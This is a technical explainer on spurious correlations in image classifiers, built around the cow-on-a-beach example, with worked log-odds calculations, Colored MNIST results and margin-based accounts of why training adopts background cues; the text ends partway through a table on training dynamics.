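# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: why a model that knows cows by the grass fails on the beach

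## The cow on the beach and the ideas needed to discuss it

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cow". Its builders train it on pictures that people have already labelled instead of writing the rules by hand. It learns to use whatever in those pictures predicts the label, which is sometimes the background. In this field, a spurious correlation is a link between the label and something like the background that holds in the training pictures but weakens or reverses elsewhere. A classifier that relies on such a link can score very well on all the data its builders have and then fail in a new place, as in the standard example of a cow on a beach.

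The cow on the beach comes from the first figure of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), a paper on wildlife cameras. The figure shows three photographs of cows, each with the five labels that a commercial classifier, ClarifAI, scored highest. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, "cow", "pasture" and "grass" tied for the top score of 0.99. The other two photographs were taken at the seaside, and "cow" was not among the top five labels for either. The labels were "no person" (0.99), "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore" for the second photograph, and "no person" (0.97), "mammal" (0.96), "water", "beach" and "two" for the third.

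The figure is an illustration, not an experiment, because three photographs cannot separate the effect of the background from other differences, such as the light or the size of the animal. The lists stop at the fifth label, so "cow" may have come sixth with a respectable score. ClarifAI also scored each label independently (the scores add up to far more than one), so a missing "cow" does not imply that another animal took its place. The label "mammal" on the third photograph is correct. Beery and colleagues cite the figure only to support the remark that, "anecdotally", vision algorithms transfer badly from one dataset to another. In their own experiments, they trained and tested classifiers on camera-trap images.

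### How the camel got in

That figure does not include a camel. A year later, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a training method of that name, described a hypothetical classifier for cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures used to train it come from green pastures, and most of the camel pictures come from deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, and its builders work out that it had learned a shortcut, labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

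"Invariant Risk Minimization" presents the cow story as "a thought experiment", and no network was trained on cows and camels. The paper's experiments use artificial numerical data and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. But the paper tells the cow story as something that really happened ("Bewildered, we later realize") and attaches a citation to the 2018 paper, which probably made the story easier to mistake for a real experiment.

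Later papers merged the two. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2018 paper trained a network to tell camels from cows and found that it relied on the background colour. A footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) credits the same paper with a camel-and-cow model that is confused by cows on sand. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes models that tend to mistake a cow on a yellow background for a camel, and cites the 2018 paper "via" the 2019 one. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper contains such a model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says only that a cow in an unexpected place, such as a beach, "is not classified correctly", which is about as much as the photographs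 support.

The imagined classifier has only two labels, cow and camel, so it labels any cow it gets wrong as a camel. ClarifAI had many labels available, and "cow" was not among its top five.

Researchers have since measured whether real classifiers fail in this way, but the cows and camels remain a useful thought experiment because the case is simple enough to calculate with. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a "cows versus camels" test that uses lists of numbers instead of pictures. The numbers representing the animal are a hundred times smaller than those representing the background. Such calculations require some vocabulary.

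### Loss, training and the test set

A *feature* is any property of a picture that a program can compute from the pixels and use to predict the label, such as the animal's shape or the colour of the ground. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes. Networks usually train on a smoother loss that also accounts for the confidence of the prediction, but the 0-or-1 loss is easier to use for arithmetic. The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss, which is the average over all pictures the source could produce, not just the ones collected.

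Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It pools all the training examples and looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on them. It doesn't restrict which features the classifier uses, so the classifier can rely on grass if that lowers the average loss.

To check whether a classifier has done more than memorise its examples, builders train it on one set of labelled pictures, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, which they hold back from training. The test score is a fair estimate of later performance if the training, test and later pictures are all independent draws from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of animals, backgrounds and cameras in the same proportions.

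Builders can make the training and test sets resemble each other by shuffling all their data and splitting it at random. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who assembled MNIST carefully mixed the writers so that the two sets would be similar. This mixing makes for a clean test, but it discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next, and the data a classifier meets in use hasn't been mixed this way. In the dialogue that closes the paper, one of two fictional students recalls hearing a professor call the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution "the big lie in machine learning".

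Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), develops the same ideas at greater length and gives a plainer example. The assumption is reasonable for a translation program trained on some United Nations documents and tested on others. It is false once the public starts typing in requests, because their phrasing is more colloquial and their sentences differ in length, and testing the program on more of the original documents would not change that.

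### Two countries and four groups

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution of pictures and labels, such as one country, one camera location or one hospital. Many papers call it an environment. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. *In-domain accuracy* is accuracy on held-out examples from the domains that supplied the training data, and *out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on a domain that supplied no training data.

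In the thought experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose two domains. In the first, 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in the second, from another country, 90% do. Arjovsky later names the countries as Britain and Goa, in India, where more cows go to the beach. (The percentages are then the wrong way round, but nothing hangs on it.) Neither text gives a figure for the camels, so the running example needs a few stipulations. Half the animals in every domain are cows and half are camels. There are two backgrounds, grass and sand. The shape of the animal always shows which it is. And one number, the *background agreement* p, gives the share of animals that stand on their usual background, cows on grass and camels on sand. The first country has p = 0.8 and the second has p = 0.9. With 1,000 pictures from each, the data look like this:

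| | First country (p = 0.8) | Second country (p = 0.9) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| Cows on sand | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Camels on sand | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| Camels on grass | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Each row is a *group*, meaning all the examples that share one combination of label and background. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines groups this way and contrasts the average loss, which ERM minimises, with the loss on the worst group. Accuracy on that group is the *worst-group accuracy*. It can be much lower than the average accuracy, because small groups contribute little to the average. Cows on sand, for example, make up only 150 of the 2,000 pooled pictures.

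The data come from two domains, the two countries, but somebody might use the classifier in others, so we have to specify the set of possible domains. Arjovsky includes domains with cows and camels on beach or grass in any proportion. In the running example, that means every p from 0 to 1. At p = 0, all the cows are on sand and all the camels are on grass. The *worst-case risk* of a classifier is its highest risk on any domain in the specified set.

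The set of domains has to be stated, and has to exclude some, because no classifier can work in every conceivable domain. Ahuja and colleagues show this by imagining, for any two-label classifier, a domain in which the correct label is always the opposite of the classifier's output, so its error there is 100%.

### What "spurious" means

The definition of a spurious feature depends on the same set of domains. Ahuja and colleagues define it formally for any number of features. Put simply, a feature is *invariant* over a set of domains if it carries information about the label and the probability of each label, given the feature, is the same in every domain. A feature is *spurious* if it carries information about the label in at least some of the domains, but those probabilities change between domains.

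The table is enough to check both. In the first country, 500 animals stand on grass and 400 of them are cows, so the probability of "cow" given grass is 0.8. In the second, it is 450 out of 500, or 0.9. With equal numbers of cows and camels, this probability always equals p. The probability of "cow" given a cow's shape is 1 in both countries, and we assume it is 1 in all the others. So the background is spurious and the shape is invariant. Newer theory keeps this distinction. In many of the settings that *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers, a change of domain alters how the spurious features relate to the label but not how the invariant features do.

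The meaning of "spurious" varies between papers. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, retell the cow example with agreements of 95% and 70% and add a third feature, the temperature or time at which the photograph was taken. They call this feature spurious too, but it has no bearing on the label once the shape is known, and including it only makes the estimates a little noisier. From here on, "spurious" means features that do damage, like the background.

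Now suppose the classifier will only ever see pictures from the first country, or from countries exactly like it. A picture with grass then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in every domain of the set, so the background is an invariant feature by the definition above, even though the pictures themselves haven't changed. The definition seems right here, because relying on the proportion is safe if it never changes.

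The example also shows why a spurious correlation in this sense is not a fluke. In everyday talk, the phrase suggests two things that happened to line up in a small sample, like Bell and Wang's example of an apparent link between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a new sample. The link between cows and grass would persist, with 80% of the cows on grass in a million more photographs from the first country, just as in the first thousand. Ye and colleagues list both sampling noise and selection bias in how people gather data as sources of spurious correlations, but more data of the same kind fixes only the first. Their formal definition also describes the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that is false of grass in both countries, and the problem arises because grass predicts cows rather well there.

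An older definition, from statistics, calls a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) traces this definition to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon and explains it through interventions, which change one thing and nothing else directly, to see whether the other changes as a result. A cow moved from grass to sand is still a cow, so the correlation between cows and grass must have another source. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two such sources. In confounding, both things share a common cause, as when a wet climate gives a region both its pastures and its cattle. In selection, the way people collect the data creates the link, as when photographers prefer their cows on a green hillside. Climate and photographers' preferences can differ between countries without changing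 what counts as a cow, so it is reasonable to suspect that a non-causal link will fail when the domain changes.

The causal and stability definitions agree about the background, but they don't always agree. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both follow the moon and neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious on the causal definition. Yet it is very stable, and a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Eisenstein gives a reason to expect such cases to be the exception. Complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, a change of domain usually disturbs only a few of them, and frequencies (how often cows stand on grass) are more likely to shift than basic facts (what a cow looks like). This is a rule of thumb about how the world tends to change, so it doesn't prove that the definitions coincide.

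The stability definition is the more convenient one for photographs. Applying the causal one means saying what causes what, and with pixels this is oddly hard. Does the animal cause the pixels, or do the pixels cause the label, by way of the person who looked at them and typed "cow"? The two students in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues discuss exactly this, and one of them disagrees with the professor whose lecture they both attended. Practice has gone the same way. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on the subject that Bell and Wang classified, 126 treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to carry over to new data, and only 12 used a causal definition. (A paper could count under several headings.)

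Judging a correlation by whether it holds across domains requires a list of those domains. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions a correlation should hold across, and it matters whether "new data" means another city or another continent. The list can't be calculated from the training pictures. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject, which for cows means knowing where people keep them.

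A spurious feature can still be useful. Gu and colleagues observe that a model that ignores the background is the safe choice where the agreement is 0%, but where the agreement is above 50%, it may predict less well than a model that uses the background. In the running example, ignoring the background doesn't reduce accuracy, because the shape alone is enough to classify every image. When a photograph is too blurred for that, even a person would look at the grass.

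## How a background feature earns high test accuracy

Suppose many photographs in the running example are blurry or show the animal from far away, but the background is still easy to make out. A program that uses only the animal's shape now gets 75% of the pictures right, in both countries and for both cows and camels. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures can use both shape and background, but it needs a rule for pictures where the two conflict, such as one of an animal that looks like a camel but is standing on grass.

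### Which cue wins

Pooled in equal numbers, the two countries have a background agreement of 85%. The calculation needs one more assumption, which is that the two cues are independent given the label. Among the cows, a misreading of the shape has to be equally likely on grass and on sand, and the same goes for the camels. The 2,000 pictures then divide like this:

| | Shape read correctly | Shape misread | Total |
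|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 1,275 | 425 | 1,700 |
| Unusual background | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

The background and shape cues disagree in 650 of the 2,000 pictures. The background indicates the right animal in 425 of these, and the shape in only 225. So the best rule follows the background whenever the cues disagree. It classifies 1,700 pictures correctly, or 85%, compared with 75% for a rule that follows the shape.

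Log-odds give the same result without the table, and they also give the confidence the classifier should have. The odds of a cue are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, for the background and 0.75/0.25, or 3, for the shape. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 1.73 and 1.10. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a paper on how to put spurious features to use, proves the general formula for combining two cues that are independent given the label:

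log-odds(cow | shape, background) = log-odds(cow | shape) + log-odds(cow | background) − log-odds(cow)

It follows from Bayes' rule. Because the cues are independent, the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the odds multiply and their logarithms add. The last term corrects for how common cows are and is zero here because half the animals are cows.

For an animal on grass that looks like a cow, the log-odds sum to 2.83, a probability of 94%. For an animal on grass that looks like a camel, the background contributes +1.73 and the shape −1.10, for a total of about 0.6 in favour of "cow", or a probability of 65% (the same as 425 out of 650). Because the background's log-odds are larger than the shape's, the shape changes the classifier's confidence but never its answer, and the classifier is exactly as accurate as one that uses the background alone.

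On a test set drawn at random from the same pictures, this rule scores about 85%. In a domain where p = 0.1, it scores 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while shape alone would still give 75%. The classifier's confidence is also badly wrong there. Out of 1,000 pictures from that domain, both cues indicate the correct label in 75 and the wrong label in 225. The classifier is 94% confident in all 300 answers, but only a quarter of them are correct.

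Background agreement is above 75% in each country, so the best rule for either country alone would also follow the background. Pooling the countries therefore doesn't explain the choice of rule.

"Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" includes an experiment with almost the same numbers. The inputs are two artificial cues. One matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The other matches it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain. A small network trained with ERM averaged 9.9% accuracy in the test domain over 100 runs. ERM scored 11.6% on a second artificial dataset, where the stable cue directly influences the unstable one, so the collapse doesn't depend on the cues being exactly independent.

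### When the shape is easier to read

Now suppose the photographs are sharper, and the shape alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. The shape's log-odds rise to 2.94, above the background's 1.73, so the best rule follows the shape whenever the two disagree. It scores 95% both on the pooled pictures and in the domain where p = 0.1, because the background no longer decides any answer.

The background still affects the confidence. For an animal on grass that looks like a cow, the log-odds total 4.68, a probability of 99%. For an animal on sand that looks like a cow, they total 1.21, or about 77%. Someone who only wants the label can ignore the difference. But a system that sends every picture with a confidence below 80% to a human reviewer would send every cow on sand whose shape the classifier had read correctly. It would not send the cows on sand that the classifier had mistaken for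 camels, because shape and background then both indicate a camel and the confidence is 99%.

Those confidences are accurate only for the pooled pictures. At p = 0.1, answers given with 77% confidence are right more than 99% of the time, while those given with 99% confidence are right only 68% of the time.

This matters because networks usually train on a loss that takes confidence into account. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. On the pooled pictures, the best rule that uses only the shape has an average loss of 0.20, and the best rule that uses both cues has an average loss of 0.14. ERM therefore favours the two-cue rule, even though both rules give the same answers. At p = 0.1, the loss of the two-cue rule rises to 0.44, while that of the shape-only rule stays at 0.20.

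The background helps less as the shape predicts the label more accurately. If the shape is right 99% of the time, its log-odds are 4.60. If it is always right, its log-odds are infinite and the background adds nothing. In the original thought experiment, the shape is always right, which Arjovsky calls a "peculiarity" of the example in his thesis. A model trained on unlimited data from a single country would learn to use the shape, which matches the label perfectly, over the green background, which matches it at most 90% of the time.

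So the log-odds explain why a classifier would rely on the background when the shape is hard to read, but not why the imagined network did so with easy pictures of cows. The shape is enough to classify those pictures, and the best possible rule does not need the grass. The explanation therefore has to involve how training arrives at a rule from a limited number of pictures.

### What shuffling does to the test

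In the blurry pictures, shape identifies the animal correctly 75% of the time. The builders shuffle all 2,000 pictures and hold back 400 for testing. About 340 of the 400 will show an animal on its usual background, and chance will rarely change that number by more than a dozen or so. The rule that follows the background therefore scores close to 85%, as it did in training, and a larger test set would bring the score even closer to 85%. The measurement is sound, since the classifier would achieve 85% on more pictures from the same mixture of countries.

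Shuffling also removes the only sign in the data that the background is unreliable. Before the shuffle, the data showed that the background agreed with the label 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, while the shape was right 75% of the time in both. Afterwards, only the averages of 85% and 75% are left, and the background looks like the better cue. Two countries with agreement rates of 70% and 100%, or two with 85% each, would produce the same pooled data.

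Splitting the shuffled pictures again doesn't restore the information. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, two random subsets of a large dataset follow the same distribution, so the agreement in each half would still be about 85%.

Recording which country each picture came from is necessary but not enough. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a common way to choose between trained models. The builders set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. In the running example, they would pick the background rule, which scores 85% against the shape rule's 75%. Scoring the countries separately doesn't help, because the background rule scores 80% in one and 90% in the other, while the shape rule scores 75% in both. The builders would prefer the shape rule only if they valued its stable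 accuracy enough to accept a lower score in every country they have data from.

Whether builders should use empirical risk minimization (ERM) depends on where the classifier will be used. ERM assumes that training and test examples share a distribution, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note is untestable. According to Arjovsky's thesis, ERM is still "essentially the best" choice when future domains come from the same source as the training domains, and the builders care about average accuracy and know nothing else about the problem.

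In the running example, the background rule's accuracy in any domain is p, so its average accuracy is the average p of the domains where people use it. If nine domains have p = 0.85 and a tenth has p = 0.1, the average is 77.5%, which still beats the shape rule's 75%. Judged by average accuracy, the builders were right to choose the background rule, even though it is correct only 10% of the time for users in the tenth domain.

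### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated this arithmetic by training a network on Colored MNIST, a modified version of the grey handwritten digits in MNIST. They first gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 0.25, so even a perfect reader of digits would agree with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green based on its final label. Red matched label 1 and green matched label 0 for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain.

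These percentages match those in the blurry version of the running example, with the digit replacing the animal's shape and the colour replacing the background. The best rule for the pooled training domains should therefore follow the colour, scoring 85% on new pictures from those domains and 10% in the test domain. Over ten runs, the network trained with ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain.

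No rule can expect to beat 85% on new pictures from the training domains, so the network's extra 2.4 points there probably come from scoring it on pictures it had partly memorised. Its test accuracy of 17.1%, rather than 10%, suggests that the digit had some influence. If the network had followed the digit in about one in nine of the pictures where digit and colour disagreed, its test accuracy would have risen from 10% to about 17%, and its accuracy in the training domains would have fallen by about one point.

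The digits were readable without colour. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained the same kind of network on grey versions of the pictures, it scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain, close to the 75% limit. The network trained on the coloured pictures could have learned to use the digits too, but its training accuracy would have been about 14 points lower.

Later experiments found the same reliance on colour, though the size of the failure varied. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, which used a different training setup, ERM scored 27.9% on the reversed domain. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) examined the list of numbers the network computes for each picture before assigning a label. When plotted in two dimensions, these lists formed two separate clusters, one for each colour, regardless of which digit the picture showed.

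Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a much higher figure for ERM on Colored MNIST, 52.0%, because they hid each of the three domains in turn and averaged the results. When the reversed domain is hidden, the log-odds calculation gives an accuracy of 10%, as before. When either of the others is hidden, the training data includes the reversed domain, and the pooled colour agreement drops to 50% or 45%. Colour is then almost useless, so the best rule follows the digit and the predicted accuracy is 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53.3%, close to the measured figure, so an average near chance can come from two fairly good results and one terrible one.

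Colored MNIST is good evidence that ERM uses an unstable cue when that cue is the better predictor in the training data, but it provides little evidence about cows in sharp photographs. Label noise limits the accuracy of predictions based on the digit to 75%, so the network that relied on colour was close to the best rule for its training data. Arjovsky and colleagues also chose to reverse the link between colour and label at test time, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar reversals happen in photographs.

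### The case for using the background

The same log-odds can also be a reason to keep the background. If the agreement is 85% wherever people use the classifier, removing the background from the blurry pictures lowers accuracy by ten points and brings no benefit. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) objects to dismissing frequent pairings of objects and backgrounds as "spurious correlations". In one of its examples, the surroundings make it easier to identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. In another, the surroundings mislead, because a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall is easy to mistake for a snow leopard.

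People also use context to recognise objects. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) recounts early line-drawing experiments in which people recognised objects more easily in scenes where they belonged. Later researchers criticised the method, which made people choose between fixed answers, and had difficulty replicating the effect. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* describes context as helping people when it fits the object and hindering them when it doesn't. In its experiments, both people and models did worse with full scenes than with pictures cropped to the object, but people's performance fell less. People seem better than models at disregarding context when it misleads.

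Backgrounds contain a lot of information. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the objects out of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used software to fill the holes. Six representative models still named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. In the opposite test, with the object on a black, white or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Context can also reduce accuracy. When they pasted objects onto other real backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most closely related ones.

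Some of the 12 to 16 points may come from the blank background being unusual, rather than from the loss of context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studied a related task, retrieving pictures of similar objects, and found that removing the context broke far more matches than it fixed. For one of the models, many of the broken matches had moved towards other objects on plain backgrounds, as if plainness were a feature of the object. But performance also dropped sharply when the replacement background kept some of the original's statistics, such as its mix of colours, so plainness can't be the whole explanation.

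Janouskova and colleagues avoided blank backgrounds by cropping. An automatic detector found the object, and a classifier then labelled either the whole picture or only the crop. These are their results for one type of network, ConvNeXt, with accuracy in per cent:

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| FungiTastic (species of fungi) | 47.6 | 45.0 |
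| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds and viewpoints) | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong) | 10.4 | 30.0 |
| Spawrious (dog breeds with changed backgrounds) | 37.9 | 94.3 |

For FungiTastic and Spawrious, the network that labelled the crops had also been trained on crops. The fungi are the clearest case of useful context in the table, because many species grow only in certain conditions, which the background shows, and related specimens often grow side by side. Yet cropping lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, and Janouskova and colleagues think some of that loss may have occurred because fungi were harder for the detector to locate. The gains on unfamiliar backgrounds are much larger, but they are only partly due to removing the background, since a crop also enlarges the object. Simply cutting out the centre of each ObjectNet picture raised accuracy to 37.5%.

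Cropping lowered accuracy more for SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, which fell from 82.1% to 77.2% on the ImageNet validation set. Janouskova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Taesiri and others, who trained one classifier on objects and another on backgrounds. The background classifier was right about nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong. This strongly suggests that the two classifiers make different mistakes, which is when combining object and background cues helps most.

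Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, consider a classifier for dogs and fish trained on sketches and photographs. Only the photographs have backgrounds, such as a house or the ocean, so a method that keeps only the features shared by both domains discards the backgrounds. They prove that if such a domain-specific feature carries information about the label that the other domain lacks, then keeping only the shared features loses exactly that much information.

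We can calculate a similar loss for the blurry cows and camels. Choosing between two equally likely labels takes one bit of information. The shape supplies 0.19 bits on average, and the shape and background together supply 0.49, so discarding the background loses 0.30 bits.

The theorem is about the domains that supplied the data, and Bui and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the extra information will be relevant in a new one. Their definition of "invariant" also differs from the one used for the cows, because it requires a feature to have the same distribution in every domain, whatever its relation to the label. Grass would be invariant by this definition, since half of all the animals in each country stand on it. The theorem therefore supports using a background that appears in only some domains, but it doesn't address the risk that the relation between grass and the label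 will change.

A reversed background is still informative if the reversal is known. At p = 0.1, the rule "grass means camel, sand means cow" is right 90% of the time, more often than going by the blurry shape. "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" confirms this on Colored MNIST, where a network trained with ERM on labelled pictures from the reversed domain scored 89.9% in that domain. The harm comes from using the colour's old meaning in a domain where it no longer applies. The paper also proposes a way to learn the new meaning without labels, using the digit's shape as a guide, but this still requires pictures from the new domain. Without them, the builders can't tell whether the background will help or mislead.

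## Why training adopts the background even when the animal's shape is enough

The log-odds do not explain why a network would rely on the grass when the shape alone always identifies the animal correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause by removing everything that makes the task hard, starting with a case so simple that the failure does not occur.

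### The four-point puzzle

Let a cow's shape count as +1 and a camel's as −1, and let grass count as +1 and sand as −1. Every picture is then one of four points, one for each group. A linear classifier gives each picture a score,

score = w_s × shape + w_b × background

and answers "cow" if the score is above zero and "camel" if it is below. The *margin* of a picture is its score, multiplied by −1 if the animal is a camel, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Doubling both weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, so margins mean something only relative to the *norm* of the weights, √(w_s² + w_b²). The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm that gives every training picture a margin of at least 1.

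Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry and others proved that if some linear classifier gets every training picture right, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier (up to a scaling of the weights) when it runs for long enough.

In the four-point case, an animal on its usual background has a margin of w_s + w_b, and an animal on the other background has a margin of w_s − w_b. The smallest weights that bring both margins up to 1 are w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. A positive w_b would raise the first margin but lower the second by the same amount, so w_s would have to grow to compensate. The proportions make no difference, because one cow on sand imposes the same condition as a thousand. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, even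 if 99% of the animals are on their usual background.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and added a two-valued feature to stand in for the background. As they raised the feature's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, accuracy fell steadily on test images where the feature always matched the wrong class. They found a similar result with two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

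Neither task is hard in any obvious way. Nagarajan and colleagues call a task easy if it meets five conditions:

1. The shape determines the label in every domain.
2. The mix of shapes is the same in every domain.
3. Among animals of one kind, the background is unrelated to the details of the shape.
4. The background takes only two values in training.
5. The classifier receives shape and background as separate inputs.

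Each condition excludes a simpler reason for failure. Colored MNIST breaks the first because some of its labels are flipped. Nagarajan and colleagues broke the fourth by giving each MNIST digit a second channel of faint pixels, each of which matched the label only 55% or 60% of the time in training. Hundreds of such pixels added together almost always indicate the correct label, and accuracy fell to zero in a test domain where none of them matched. They broke the fifth by drawing a line through one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class. Brightening the line at test time lowered the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, by at least 27 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they blanked out the rest of that channel, so that the line no longer overlapped with the picture.

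### Why a few exceptions are cheap to fit

The four points leave out the fact that some animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the shape value of a cow ranges from 1, for an animal in full view, down to 0.2 for one mostly hidden behind a fence, with the same values below zero for camels. The sign is still always right, so shape is still enough. Now suppose the training pictures include some mostly hidden animals on their usual background, but all the exceptions (cows on sand and camels on grass) are in full view. The conditions on the weights become

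- 0.2 w_s + w_b ≥ 1 for the hardest pictures with the usual background
- w_s − w_b ≥ 1 for the exceptions

A classifier that uses only the shape needs w_s = 5. The maximum-margin classifier has w_s = 1.67 and w_b = 0.67, with a norm of only 1.8, and gets every training picture right. But it gives a mostly hidden cow on sand a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and labels it "camel". It makes the same mistake with any cow on sand whose shape value is below 0.4.

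This can happen just because the exceptions are few. If one picture in 500 shows a mostly hidden animal, there is a 97% chance that the 1,700 pooled pictures with the usual background include at least one such picture, and a 55% chance that the 300 exceptions include none.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew, and their general argument needs only two norms. Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest norm with which shape alone gives every training picture a margin of 1, and let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm that does the same for the exceptions only. Now give the background a weight of 1. That is enough for all the pictures with the usual background. It takes 1 away from the margin of each exception, so the shape has to supply 2 there, which takes twice w_min. The squared norm of this solution is

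1 + 4‖w_min‖²

against ‖w_all‖² for shape alone. In the example with the fence, that is 5 against 25. (The argument also requires that w_min doesn't push the other pictures to the wrong side. In their data, adding that requirement barely changed the norm.)

Their first theorem turns the comparison into limits on the background weight. Writing r for ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and leaving out some small terms,

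1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are very rare, r is close to 0 and the background weight is at least about 1. Reversing the background then lowers a margin of 1 by 2, which makes the answer wrong. When exceptions are as common as the other examples, r is close to 1 and the weight has to be close to 0. In between, the limits are loose. With the fence, r is 0.2, and the theorem's limits on the weight are 0.11 and 4.

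The theorem requires r to be small, which Nagarajan and colleagues observed in data but did not derive. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the norm needed to fit the pictures grew with the number of pictures. They suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples, as in the fence calculation.

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In a ten-class CIFAR-10 task, they drew coloured lines on each picture, and the colours matched the class in half of the training pictures. A ResNet lost at least ten points of accuracy when the match no longer held. In a second task, classifying cats and dogs, colour was unrelated to the label. Almost all of the 18,000 training pictures had a blue tint, and about 20 had a green one. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test picture was green, though the drop was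 smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green. This second result stretches the idea of a spurious correlation quite far. They attribute it to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody could see by looking at the pictures.

The clearest numbers come from a task without images, in which a linear classifier predicts obesity from a person's habits and measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues selected training data in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The maximum-margin classifier trained on this data correctly classified about 99.5% of test cases where transport use matched the label and 57.2% of those where it didn't. The same kind of classifier made no errors on the test set when trained on the original data, where transport use was almost unrelated to the label.

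### Why the background weight fades so slowly

On the four points, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, but training has to stop at some point. All the weights start at zero, so every picture has the same loss, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average agreement between its cue and the label. That average is 1 for the shape. For the background it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.7 at the pooled agreement of p = 85%. The first step therefore gives the background 70% as much weight as the shape.

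What happens next has an exact solution if the steps are very small and the loss of a picture is e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logarithmic loss. Each margin then grows at a rate that depends only on itself and on the share of pictures that have it. In Nagarajan and colleagues' solution, after training time t,

- w_s + w_b = ln(1 + 2pt)
- w_s − w_b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.85, this gives:

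| Training time t | w_s | w_b | w_b / w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.29 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.57 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
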